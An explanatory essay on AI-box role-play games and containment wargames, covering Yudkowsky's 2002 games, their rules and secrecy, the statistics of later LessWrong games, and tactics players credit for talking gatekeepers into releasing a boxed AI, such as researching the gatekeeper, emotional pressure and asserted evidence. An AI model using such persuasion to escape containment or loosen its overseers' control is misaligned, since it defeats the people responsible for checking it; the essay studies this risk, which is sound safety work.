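# Role-play and games about AI containment: what they teach about persuasion risk and how far they count as evidence

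## The argument about sealed AI systems and why people began to act it out

AI containment means keeping an AI system cut off from the world except through channels that people monitor. Writers on AI safety proposed it as a precaution against systems that might become more capable than their makers and pursue aims their makers do not share. Its best-known weakness is that people can be persuaded. An AI that can talk to people might convince them to give it something it should not have, a danger called persuasion risk.

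Since 2002 people have acted out the problem. In an AI-box game, two people converse by text. One plays a confined AI and tries to win its release, and the other, the gatekeeper, alone decides whether to grant it. Other groups hold tabletop exercises, discussion games in which participants play ministers or executives who must deal with a dangerous system as a scenario unfolds. A facilitator describes the world and decides what each action achieves. Both formats have precedents in military wargaming, which goes back to eighteenth-century Prussia, and in psychology experiments. How far their outcomes count as evidence about real AI systems depends a good deal on what one hopes to learn.

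### The box and the person beside it

The proposal is to put an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its original programmers, and to leave it there until they are sure that it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, described it in roughly those words in 2002, on a web page that opens with a dialogue between a defender of the box and a critic.

Containment is a respectable engineering idea. Designers can run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated computer system with tight limits on what goes in and out, and they can use mathematical proof to reduce the chance of a security flaw in the hardware or software. The AI can still answer narrow technical questions, but containment makes it less useful by limiting what it can do in the world. An AI that only answers questions loses the least usefulness. Even sympathetic writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom,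 recommend containment only as a supplement to giving the AI acceptable aims.

None of this engineering protects the channel through which the AI communicates. An AI is useless if nobody can hear it, so somebody has to read what it writes, and somebody must eventually decide whether to let it out. The critic in Yudkowsky's dialogue answers that "Humans are not secure", because a mind that thinks faster and better than its keeper would make the keeper want to release it. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge had made a similar point in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, he argued, you would surely come up with some helpful advice that would also set you free.

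The defender is unmoved. Whatever the AI comes up with, "I can always just say no."

The argument stalls at this point. The defender predicts that they would not change their mind, because they cannot imagine a message that would persuade them. The critic believes such a message exists but cannot say what it is. If the critic suggested one, it would be a message a human had thought of, and the defender, reading it calmly during an argument, would reply that it has no effect. Failing to suggest one would not settle the question either, because the critic's claim is about a mind far better at finding such messages than anyone in the conversation.

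Yudkowsky got around this by having a human play the AI. If a human can talk a determined gatekeeper into opening the box, a more capable mind presumably can too. A human's failure, however, shows very little about what a superhuman AI could do. The argument also assumes that persuasive skill rises, or at least does not fall, with general ability, and that the person playing the gatekeeper behaves as a real one would. Yudkowsky played twice in 2002, for stakes of $10 and $20, and refused to say how he had persuaded the gatekeepers.

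### What acting adds to thinking

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why playing a scene can teach people more than thinking it through in a 1987 essay on war games, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. Games stimulate people, Schelling wrote, and let them try out policies that they would not yet want to propose in earnest. Straightforward analysis could in principle reach the same insights, but however rigorous the analysis, a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent in a game can supply some of the missing items. The same limit applies to the defender of the box, whose case amounts to listing everything an AI might say and answering "no" to each.

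Another benefit of role-play is that players have to decide. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) is a history of the political wargames that researchers built in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, the institute where much of American nuclear strategy took shape. It quotes W. P. Davison's reflections on the version that RAND's social scientists designed. Participants who had called in print or in the classroom for "bold, imaginative policies" usually became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised once they had to choose. Davison wrote that a sense of crushing responsibility sometimes made the game exhausting. A gatekeeper would not necessarily become more cautious too, but people who say "I would say no" are also speaking before they have to choose, and the RAND games show how poorly such statements can predict conduct.

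RAND's mathematicians built a rival game in the same period, on much simpler assumptions about the world, and the contrast is a warning that a game's outcome depends partly on its design. Their players used nuclear weapons several times, while players in the social scientists' game never did. In one session of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged hydrogen bombs in the early moves, and a third player, representing a synthetic Middle East, then occupied them both. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to the greater realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions and made them feel the weight of what they were doing. That explanation is plausible, though the games differed in their players as well as their rules.

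*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) collects five conditions from earlier writers that make a question better suited to role-play. The outcome should depend on the interacting decisions of several agents, and their options should be ambiguous or poorly known. Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together, large changes should be expected, and the decision-makers should be in conflict. An international crisis over a dangerous AI meets all five conditions. The AI-box game meets most of them on a small scale, with two agents in open conflict and no list of the arguments that either might use, but it includes no organisations, whereas a real gatekeeper would probably have colleagues.

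### Four uses of an outcome

People draw four quite different kinds of conclusion from games, and each needs its own kind of support.

An existence claim is a claim that something can happen, and one genuine instance proves it. If a single gatekeeper who was determined to refuse chooses to let the AI player out, then text alone can overcome that sort of determination, at least once. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments on this ground in 1983, writing that their findings "show what can occur, even if it rarely does". But the instance has to be genuine, and a gatekeeper who opens the box for a side payment, by a typing mistake, or to help a friend's demonstration proves nothing about persuasion by AI. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) warns that a wargame cannot prove a theory, because too many variables are at work to establish what caused what.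 Mook's argument still holds, because the claim that something can happen is much weaker than the claim that it does happen for a particular reason.

Estimating the release rate, the share of games in which the gatekeeper lets the AI out, is far more demanding. Concluding that, say, three gatekeepers in ten would give way requires a fair sample of gatekeepers playing under realistic conditions. The Strategy Bridge's *Communicating Uncertainty in #Wargaming Outcomes* points out that the result of any single wargame is only one of many possible results. A handful of games narrows the estimate very little. If the true release rate were 30%, two games would still both end in release 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). More games do not help if the gatekeepers are unrepresentative. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated the box and said that they could not imagine how even a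 superhuman AI would persuade them. Those opponents were a sensible choice for showing that a gatekeeper can be persuaded, but a poor sample for estimating how often that happens. If players publish surprising outcomes more often than expected ones, the tally is distorted further.

Games can also expose a mechanism or a gap in a plan. In an interview for the American broadcaster WGBH, a participant in the crisis games of the early 1960s recalled one in which French, British, German and American players tried out a new procedure. Their governments had agreed to divide a crisis into three stages, with decisions fixed in advance for each. After two and a half days, everybody agreed that the procedure had shifted the players' argument from what to do next to which stage they were in. A better-known game, Dark Winter (2001), simulated a bioterrorist attack. According to RAND's *How Can Wargaming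 Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020), it revealed how ill prepared the federal government was for a large-scale health emergency.

A finding of this kind needs a record that others can inspect. With one, anybody can check whether the plan has the flaw, so it hardly matters how lifelike the game was. The first AI-box games left no such record because the players had agreed to keep the conversations secret. As a result, nobody else could study or prepare against whatever weakness Yudkowsky found in his gatekeepers.

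Avin and colleagues say that one of the two main purposes of their game is to train AI developers and policy professionals. They had tested it at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Showing that the training works would require measuring players before and after the game. They report that most players wanted to play again and many wanted to read more, which is encouraging but is weak evidence that anybody learned something. Davison came closer by observing that the RAND players judged real foreign-policy decisions differently afterwards, but that too is an impression.

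### Whether a result holds outside the game

External validity is the degree to which a result from a game or study holds outside it. A study that lacks it can still be useful. W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research* gives the example of Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an authority figure commanded people to harm someone else. Few people ever face such a command, but the study helps explain why people have obeyed similar ones. An estimated rate with poor external validity is useless, however, because the number is meant to apply outside the study.

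For a long time, there was no real case of AI containment to which a game's results could be applied. In 2002, no one had ever guarded a superhuman AI. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) explains that researchers use wargames to study rare events and topics where evidence is hard to observe. But games about the future often concern opponents that do not yet exist, so *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published by War on the Rocks, argues that it is better to learn from wargames than to try to prove things with them. The lack of data that makes a game attractive also means that nobody can check its results.

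Participants may do what they think the organiser expects. The classic account is Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). When casual acquaintances were asked for a favour and then told to do five push-ups, they usually replied "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?" Other volunteers spent hours adding up rows of random digits, tearing each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and starting on the next. These were informal trials with three or four people to a group. Orne argued that volunteers want to be a "good subject", so they pick up cues about the study's purpose, which Orne called demand characteristics, and act in ways that serve it, largely without noticing. If the expectation is too obvious, they may bias their behaviour in the opposite direction in an effort to be honest.

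Later measurements suggest the effect is modest. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (Coles and colleagues) pooled 52 studies that had openly manipulated cues about their hypotheses. On average, people shifted towards the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find a large shift towards the hypothesis or a moderate shift away from it. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,252 people. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger, and some first read that the researchers expected them to give more than they normally would. Of that group, 57% believed the study's hypothesis was about large gifts, compared with 14% of those who were told nothing. They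 gave 35 cents on average and the others gave 32, a difference that chance could easily explain.

This offers little reassurance about the AI-box game, because Woodley and colleagues studied strangers who read a line of text on a screen. A gatekeeper spends two hours or more in conversation with an opponent, and in the 2002 games that opponent had also proposed the experiment. An observer could not tell whether a gatekeeper had yielded to the AI or obliged the organiser, and the gatekeeper might not know either. Gatekeepers may equally feel pressure to refuse, since one who has said in public that no argument could work has a reputation to protect.

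Some players resist their organisers. In the 1960s crisis games, the control team fed both sides misinformation to provoke them into aggressive moves, but according to the WGBH interview this rarely worked. The speaker thought senior American officials were too cautious to do anything in a game that they would have considered reckless in reality. But those officials were rehearsing a version of their own jobs, and a volunteer who plays gatekeeper for an evening has no similar habit of caution to rely on.

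### From sealed boxes to connected systems

The first players imagined a sealed AI, but most AI systems are no longer sealed. By late 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and developers routinely connect their models to the internet and let them act there on a user's behalf. Sealed environments remain in use mainly for testing and especially sensitive work. They can also fail without the AI persuading anyone to let it out. In 2026 several of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, gained access to the internet during a series of cyberattacks.

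People still decide what AI systems may do, but they now do so in more situations. Executives approve the release of a new model, an administrator decides which passwords an agent may hold, and an office worker clicks to let it send a payment or delete a folder. Persuasion is now a risk in a great many small decisions like these, and most of the people who make them have never thought of themselves as gatekeepers. Researchers can also measure how persuasive real models are by testing them on people, which nobody could do in 2002.

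The rules Yudkowsky drew up after the second game assume one gatekeeper with sole power over the decision and a recognised right to make it. They exclude the case where security is so lax that an AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone. Most permissions in 2026 are closer to the janitor's than to the gatekeeper's. If a forewarned gatekeeper gives way, it is reasonable to fear that the janitor would too, but the janitor might hand over the phone even if the gatekeeper holds out.

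## The first AI-box games, played by Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky played the first AI-box game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell and the second that July against David McFadzean. He promised the gatekeepers $10 and $20, respectively, for keeping the AI in the box, but both let it out. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the results to a mailing list on 6 July and linked to rules he had written for future games.

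Yudkowsky (2008), in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, recalls that McFadzean, the second gatekeeper, knew about the first release, thought it proved nothing, and could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI might say to change his mind. The game lasted about four hours, according to Yudkowsky (2002) in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. McFadzean could have stopped after the two compulsory hours and collected his $20, so Yudkowsky succeeded partly by keeping him talking.

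People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk them into opening the box. A gatekeeper who gave in would now lose a large sum instead of missing out on a small one. These challengers seemed to him curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. His own policy should have ruled them out, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped.

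Yudkowsky wrote that he did not like "the person I turned into when I started to lose", and that the effort wrecked him for that day and the day after. In the comments under the 2008 post, he added that he had been practising abilities he did not think he should practise, and that the gatekeepers had probably not understood what they were agreeing to, so their consent was not really informed. A university ethics board would presumably have the same doubts about a study that lets one participant put any psychological pressure they like on another, which could make better evidence harder to get.

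Five games are too few to show that having more money at stake protects a gatekeeper. Both low-stakes games ended in release and only one of the three high-stakes games did, but if the stakes made no difference and the three releases fell at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would be among them three times in ten. The kind of gatekeeper also changed with the stakes. Russell Wallace, one of the two who refused to release the AI, commented that he had been too absorbed to think about the money, and that if there had been an earthquake he would probably have worked it into the scene before leaving the keyboard. The gatekeeper who released the AI in a high-stakes game had intended to be indifferent to the money.

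### What each rule is for

In 2002, the players agreed on only two conditions, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the rest of the rules after the second game. He reports that he had voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both games, but wishes he had set the gatekeeper's rules earlier. He may have written some of those in response to things that Russell or McFadzean tried, but outsiders can only guess which ones.

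The gatekeeper must actually talk to the AI until the minimum time is up. The gatekeeper may not turn away to listen to classical music, or threaten to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it argues for its freedom. The dispute is about whether words can change a mind, so the gatekeeper has to listen to them. The game therefore tests people who have to keep listening, whereas a real keeper could walk away after ten minutes, and a laboratory might be wise to tell its staff to do so.

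The person playing the AI cannot offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as $100 after the game, or hire thugs to make threats. Within the fiction, the AI can promise anything. Without this rule, a gatekeeper might release the AI only because the $100 is more than the $10 paid for holding out. Read literally, the rule also forbids the stakes of the three later games, because the only money it allows is the AI player's payment to a gatekeeper who holds out.

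The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper decides to release the AI. It doesn't count if a trick question leads the gatekeeper to type "You are out", or if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint or grants a limited internet connection, even one that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Yudkowsky wanted to test the claim that an AI could change what its keeper wants. The rule makes the game harder to win than a real escape would be, since a real AI might need only one such mistake from its keeper.

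Other rules help the AI player, especially the one letting them dictate the result of every test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say they have provided one, and both treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that a week has passed. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player describes what the inspection finds, on the assumption that an advanced AI could rewrite its code or disguise its thoughts.

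The rule is needed because the AI player can't actually cure cancer during a chat, so a gatekeeper could otherwise win by asking for a cure. But the rule also lets the AI player simply assert evidence that a real system would have to produce. One commenter under *Shut up and do the impossible!* thought this might be enough to persuade him, because the AI player could prove the AI's good intentions just by declaring that proof existed. The gatekeeper can defend against this by disregarding the result of any test.

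The game has only one gatekeeper, who may ask the AI to respond to advice from imaginary friends but may not consult real ones or convene a committee. This rule fits the claim in dispute, which was about what a single person could withstand after making up their mind, but it fits sensible security practice much less well. In Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on a forum for players of a science-fiction game, one participant passed on a colleague's counterexample that prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, yet few talk their way out, because a system makes the decision and can check and punish a disloyal guard. Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of an AI's outside links to people who have little or no contact with it. Yudkowsky listed several committee versions of the game as worth trying, including one in which the AI can speak to each member in secret,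 but said he did not have time to play them.

In return, the gatekeeper may resist by any means as long as he keeps talking. He can use logic or illogic, flatly refuse, or drop out of character and point out that he is chatting with another human and nobody is in danger. The defender of the box had claimed to be able to "just say no", and the game could not test that claim if the gatekeeper had to answer every argument on its merits. The rule also makes it hard to dismiss a release as a lost debate, because the gatekeeper could lose every argument and still keep the AI in.

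The AI player, in turn, is free to lie and to ignore the ordinary ethics of persuasion. Like a real gatekeeper, the person playing the gatekeeper cannot tell whether the AI is honest.

If the players disagree about the rules, the gatekeeper decides. On the mailing list, Michael Wiik had called the exercise ridiculous because the AI player might lie, starting with the promise to follow the protocol. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has to announce the release, so the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting such consent "shows something in itself". Perhaps it does, but a gatekeeper who agrees to bend the rules may be making a concession to the other player, without having been persuaded by the AI character to release it.

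The rules are not meant to make the contest fair. When another list member, Anders Sandberg, proposed running the game as a role-playing scenario, Yudkowsky was interested but asked him to label it as role-play in any report. Role-players want both sides to have a fair chance of winning, but Yudkowsky's experiment would have answered its question even if the AI player had no chance.

### From a human persuader to a superhuman one

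Set out in steps, the argument from these games runs as follows.

1. A gatekeeper is confident that nothing an AI could say would make them open the box.
2. A human, using text alone, gets that gatekeeper to open it voluntarily.
3. So the gatekeeper's confidence was mistaken.
4. A more capable mind would persuade at least as well as the human did.
5. So the gatekeeper should not count on being able to refuse a superhuman AI.

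In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Finney (2002) found the results impressive but noted that the gatekeepers had only said they were firmly committed to keeping the AI in the box. He wanted to know why they wished to keep it there and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. A gatekeeper without good answers would have had only a weak commitment to begin with. Finney suggested holding a public conversation with the gatekeeper before each game, in which third parties would ask such questions and offer reasons for keeping the AI in. Readers of the transcript could then judge how committed the gatekeeper was, and would be more impressed if he changed his mind.

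Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it the next time he set up a game, but his 2008 account of the three later games does not mention any public questioning. It would have been worth doing, because it would have taken very little effort and would not have required the players to disclose anything about the game itself. It would also have affected the gatekeepers, who would have started the game with rehearsed reasons and an audience they did not want to disappoint. A release would then have been stronger evidence, but a refusal would have been a somewhat weaker guide to how unprepared people would respond.

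The second step holds only if the gatekeeper opened the box for a reason that could also arise with a real AI. Several commenters on the 2008 post guessed that Yudkowsky had argued that giving in would do some good, because people might take the dangers of AI more seriously if they heard about it. The commenters disagreed about whether such an argument breaks the ban on real-world inducements. Even if the rules allow it, a win achieved this way would not support the second step, because the publicity value of a game is no reason to open a real box. Yudkowsky denies that there was any "super-clever special trick" and says he did not violate the spirit of the experiment. Wallace vouched for the conduct of his own game in similar terms, though that one ended in refusal. There is no particular reason to disbelieve either of them, but the second step rests entirely on the word of participants.

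If the second step holds, so does the third, which refutes the inference from "I can't imagine being persuaded" to "I could not be persuaded". Yudkowsky argues that failing to think of a convincing argument shows only that your brain has not found one yet. In 2002 two people thought they could not be persuaded because they could not imagine it, and both were wrong. Others who feel the same way now have some reason to doubt that feeling, even if whatever worked on McFadzean would not have worked on them.

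The fourth step is that a more capable mind should do no worse than the human, because it could send the same messages or better ones. That holds only if persuasive skill keeps pace with general ability, and a system could surpass every mathematician and still be bad at persuading a suspicious keeper. The step also assumes that the situation stays the same, which it would not. Russell and McFadzean knew that nothing dangerous would happen if they opened the box, while a real keeper might expect a catastrophe and be much more stubborn. On the other hand, a real AI could offer real medicines and real money, and could keep asking for years. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most, and the games don't help, because the danger and the rewards were imaginary in all five.

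So the conclusion in the fifth step is reasonable as a warning. Anyone whose safety plan is their own determination to refuse should find a better one. Yudkowsky made roughly this modest case to Wiik, saying he wanted to show that people who could not imagine being persuaded were wrong. In reply to Colin Hales, he made a much stronger claim, that proposals for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, no longer matter once somebody has clearly shown that people cannot hold the AI inside. The games do not come close to showing that. Two of the five gatekeepers kept the AI in against an opponent who was trying desperately. The games also provide no evidence about a box with several keepers, or about whether containment would usefully delay a system only slightly cleverer than its guards.

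The two refusals don't show that a human gatekeeper can contain an AI either. Wallace said he was never close to giving in, and he believed that nothing could talk him into arbitrary actions over a chat channel. But this belief assumed that the persuader had only ordinary sources of information about him. He wrote that he did not know what would happen if an AI could run endless experiments on a copy of his mind.

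### The case for secrecy and its cost

Neither player may ever reveal more than the outcome unless both consent. When a list member asked to see the logs, Yudkowsky said he did not want everyone reading them and saying "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He argued that as long as defenders of the box do not know what happened to the gatekeeper, they will find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. He added, apparently as a joke, that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer). Another reason, given in the written rules, is that players who know nobody else will read the conversation need not fear embarrassment, whether from the AI player's trickery or their own obstinacy.

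This has some merit. A persuader may spend hours finding what moves one particular person, and a stranger who reads the exchange in ten minutes, already knowing how it ends, can't feel how persuasive it was. Publishing it would have given readers a great deal of false confidence.

But secrecy hides how strong a result is. The public record is a single line announcing the release, and it would be the same if the gatekeeper gave in out of boredom or to a brilliant argument, so the reader cannot tell whether the result is worrying.

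Some readers suspected fraud. Ron Garret commented under the 2008 post that he would "defy the data", because he thought a secret payment to the gatekeeper was far more likely than a real change of mind. He added that keeping experimental data secret is anathema to science. In Byzantine Laser's thread, a participant who described himself as a scientist asked why anyone should believe that the games had taken place. Someone who knew several of the people involved replied that they seemed very sincere, but agreed that somebody should repeat the experiment properly and publish full transcripts, perhaps with some sensitive passages removed.

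Fraud seems unlikely. The 2002 gatekeepers played under their own names, and one commenter found independent traces of Nathan Russell online in five minutes. Yudkowsky also volunteered the news of his two defeats, which a hoaxer would be unlikely to do. The more serious problem is that honest players can misjudge what persuaded them, and nobody else can read the logs to check. An independent reader trusted by both players might have solved much of this problem by reading the log and reporting only whether the gatekeeper opened the box for reasons that a real AI could have given. The secrecy rule allows this, since it permits disclosure when both players consent.

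### Three releases in five games

Yudkowsky writes that although he sometimes calls the game an experiment, its results are "strictly anecdotal evidence", and he leaves readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence. An honest anecdote is enough to show that a determined gatekeeper can be persuaded at least once to release the AI, but it is nearly useless for estimating the release rate, as a short calculation shows.

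The AI was released in three of the five games, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval, computed exactly from the binomial distribution because there were so few games, runs from 14.7% to 94.7%. Three or more releases in five games would happen only 2.5% of the time if the true release rate were 14.7%, as would three or fewer if it were 94.7%. The results are therefore compatible with gatekeepers releasing the AI anywhere from about one game in seven to about eighteen in nineteen. Sixty releases in a hundred games would have narrowed the range to roughly 50% to 70%.

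Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the calculation assumes that every game had the same chance of release and that the number of games did not depend on the results. Both assumptions are doubtful. Yudkowsky could learn from one game to the next, the stakes rose by a factor of a hundred or more, and he stopped because he had started to lose. If he had stopped two games earlier, the record would be three releases out of three.

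The interval also applies only to one persuader and the sort of people who volunteered to play against him. In 2002 these were people who had argued for keeping an AI in a box, and later they were people willing to risk thousands of dollars out of curiosity. Night-shift staff at an AI company might be easier or harder to persuade than either group.

Yudkowsky recommended that players publicly announce each game and its stakes beforehand, which makes it difficult to hide an unwelcome result. His own page lists only the two releases of 2002, because he "never got around to adding" the three later games. One commenter had been ready to bet $2,000 against $100 that Yudkowsky could not persuade him. He had known only about the successes until he reached the last paragraphs of the 2008 post.

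## AI-box games played by others, and what their tally shows

Other people have since played the game, some under Yudkowsky's rules and some under their own. Most wrote up their games under pseudonyms on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded.

The longest series is also the least well documented. Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, apparently in 2002, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* records that Corwin and Yudkowsky both talked their way out on "many - but not all - occasions", but does not give the number of games Corwin won. A commenter under Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), who seemed to remember the same series, said that everybody let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who thought AI research immoral and would not discuss it past a certain point.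 The commenter called this memory "extremely fallible" and said the player might have made it all up.

The fullest accounts of single games are by Tuxedage, who played six in 2013; pinkgothic, in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015); Double, in *Gatekeeper Victory* (2022); and datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024). LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* also lists a log from 2012. The gatekeeper in that game probably refused to release the AI, since pinkgothic later looked for a published win by the AI and found none.

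| Year | Players | Rules | Money | Outcome | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Justin Corwin (AI), 26 gatekeepers | No time limit | – | "Many" releases | – |
| 2012 | MileyCyrus, Dorikka | – | – | Probably a refusal | Published |
| 2013 or earlier | Two anonymous players | Yudkowsky's | – | Release | Private |
| 2013 | Tuxedage (AI), MixedNuts | Yudkowsky's | – | Refusal | Private |
| 2013 | Fjoelsvider (AI), Tuxedage | Yudkowsky's | None | AI player conceded | Private |
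| 2013 | Tuxedage (AI), SoundLogic | Tuxedage's | $20 fee, $40 more on release | Release | Private, read by MixedNuts |
| 2013 | Tuxedage (AI), DEA7TH | Played over Skype | – | Release | Private |
| 2013 | Tuxedage (AI), Alexei | Tuxedage's, but the gatekeeper sets the facts | $300 fee, $750 more on release | Refusal | Private |
| 2013 | Tuxedage (AI), anonymous | Tuxedage's | $300 fee, $750 more on release | Refusal | Private, read by Alexei |
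| 2015 | pinkgothic (AI), Tarwedge | Tuxedage's | None | Release | Mostly published |
| 2022 | Double (AI), DaemonicSigil | Tuxedage's | None | AI player forfeited | Excerpts published, one witness |
| 2024 | Ra (AI), datawitch | Yudkowsky's, slightly altered | None | Release | Private |
| Undated | Two unnamed players | Yudkowsky's | – | Refusal | Private |

Excluding Corwin's games, gatekeepers released the AI in five of the twelve games, or 42%. If the commenter's memory is right and Corwin won 25 of his 26, including them raises the rate to 30 of 38, or 79%. The combined rate isn't worth quoting, because one person's vague recollection nearly doubles it.

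### Refusals that nobody reports

Most people expect the gatekeeper to refuse, so a gatekeeper who does has little to report. One commenter under datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered whether other people also fail to report games they "predictably" won. Another recalled winning easily in about 2015. SoundLogic had won all his games as gatekeeper before he played Tuxedage, and none of them is in the table.

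Selective reporting can distort a tally badly. Suppose people play 60 games and the gatekeeper releases the AI in three of them, a true release rate of 5%. The players report all three releases but only one refusal in five. About 11 of the 57 refusals become public, so a reader who counts the reports finds 3 releases in about 14 games, or 21%. In general, if players report every release and a share q of refusals, a true release rate of r appears as r / (r + q(1 − r)).

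The same arithmetic can be run backwards, from the table to the true release rate. If the seven refusals in the table are a fifth of all those that took place, there were 35 refusals, and the release rate was 5 in 40, or 12.5%. If they are a twentieth, it was 5 in 145, or 3.4%. Nobody knows the right fraction. Some releases may also be missing, because a gatekeeper who had boasted of being impossible to persuade might not want to report losing.

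A player who reports every game avoids much of this problem. Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3* gives his record as three wins and three losses. These figures add up only if they include the Skype game, which gets a single line in a comment that appears to be his. One of the wins was as gatekeeper, so he won two of his five games as the AI. He had played Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper partly to find out whether he had been skilful or lucky, and he published both defeats. His is the cleanest series on record, but the 95% confidence interval for two releases in five games still runs from 5% to 85%.

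### Changes to the rules

Tuxedage thought Yudkowsky's rules were too easy on the gatekeeper, who could type "k" after every message without considering it, or look at Facebook during the game. He banned the "k" replies as contrary to the spirit of the experiment and Facebook because it broke the players' immersion, and he required gatekeepers to pay attention and reply properly.

SoundLogic called the rule changes patches for a few holes, and Tuxedage thought they helped the AI player only slightly. But Tuxedage also wrote that his plan against SoundLogic depended on a fast exchange, and that the rule requiring replies had helped him. The changes improve the game as a contest but probably make it a less accurate model of a workplace, where a bored employee could plausibly only half-read the screen.

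Alexei asked for a change in the other direction. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player dictates the result of any test. Alexei worried that he might feel compelled to open the box if the AI player declared that the AI's makers had taken every care over safety. The two players tried to write rules against this, but the result was what Tuxedage called a "monstrous web", so they let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the imaginary world. Alexei held out, and later said that he would have lost under the original rule. Tuxedage refused to blame the change, since he had agreed to it expecting to win anyway. One game can't show whether the change decided the result, but Alexei's view supports the suspicion that some releases depend on evidence that the AI player merely asserts.

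Something similar came up in pinkgothic's game. The players agreed beforehand that the gatekeeper headed the project and that his engineers were competent. A colleague who later reviewed the game thought this might have encouraged the gatekeeper to trust the AI. She didn't think it had decided the outcome, but she and pinkgothic recommended that future games use a neutral setting fixed in advance.

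The gatekeeper's duty to keep listening created another loophole. Double planned to win by making the conversation too unpleasant for the gatekeeper to continue, and predicted in *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested* that the plan would work against most people. The gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, answered the opening threat with "Acknowledged", and Double eventually ran out of ideas and forfeited. A commenter objected that a real gatekeeper would turn away and call for the AI to be shut down. Double agreed that the plan went against the spirit of the game, but had wanted to win. If the plan had worked, the table would include another release that didn't result from persuasion.

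A refusal can be just as misleading. In the undated game, the AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, declaring tests illegal and consulting imaginary colleagues. By then the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the records of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had allowed nanobots designed by the AI into the atmosphere. The game counts as a refusal because the gatekeeper never formally opened the box, even though the AI had won concessions that would be disastrous in reality.

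### What players credit for the result

Accounts of releases mention preparation most often. Tuxedage spent hours planning for SoundLogic, researched his opinions and personality, and prepared far more approaches than he had time to use. Players also credit emotional pressure and immersion, where immersion means that the gatekeeper becomes absorbed enough in the fiction to respond to it as if it mattered.

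But pinkgothic won without much preparation. The plan was a rough set of notes written about a day earlier, and it mainly appealed to the gatekeeper's compassion. pinkgothic expected to lose, thought the delivery was poor, and attributed the win to chance. The two players were old role-playing partners, and Tarwedge had immersed himself in the part of gatekeeper, which pinkgothic thought made it harder for him to step outside the story. Their game seems close to the line Yudkowsky drew between role-play and experiment. Tarwedge also released the AI about two minutes after the deadline pinkgothic had announced at the start. He could have declared victory by then, but he had forgotten to check the clock.

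Knowing the other player personally seems to help in some games and hurt in others. datawitch and Ra live together, and datawitch thought this had helped Ra, but pointed out that an AI with access to someone's private messages would also know that person well. Tuxedage expected an easy win against Alexei because they had met before their game. He misjudged Alexei, and found that Alexei knew his methods better than a stranger would have.

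Gatekeepers who held out mostly describe taking control of the conversation. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to decide firmly beforehand, ask questions instead of defending a position, and drop out of character if necessary. His anonymous opponent deliberately misled him for half the game. That gatekeeper had also read Tuxedage's earlier posts and recognised what he was doing just before it was too late. Both players believed Tuxedage would probably have won if he had published less about his methods. This is a point against secrecy, because even a general description of how people had lost helped someone else resist.

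SoundLogic's second thoughts may be more useful to anyone designing safeguards. After a fair bit of reflection, he no longer endorsed his decision to release the AI. He thought the lapse had lasted too long to be momentary, and suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "phase" in which letting the AI out seemed right. A compulsory delay between the decision and the release would have caught this, as long as the AI could not keep talking to him during it. pinkgothic likewise thought Tarwedge would do well in a real job where he could step away, breathe and consult other people.

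Gatekeepers' confidence before a game did not predict the result. SoundLogic gave Tuxedage a 1% chance of winning, then raised it to 10% after hearing about his earlier games, and Tarwedge gave pinkgothic 0%, but both gatekeepers let the AI out. Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper, who gave estimates of 2% and less than 1%, did not. Tuxedage predicted no better as the AI player, putting his chances in the last two games at 90% and 85%.

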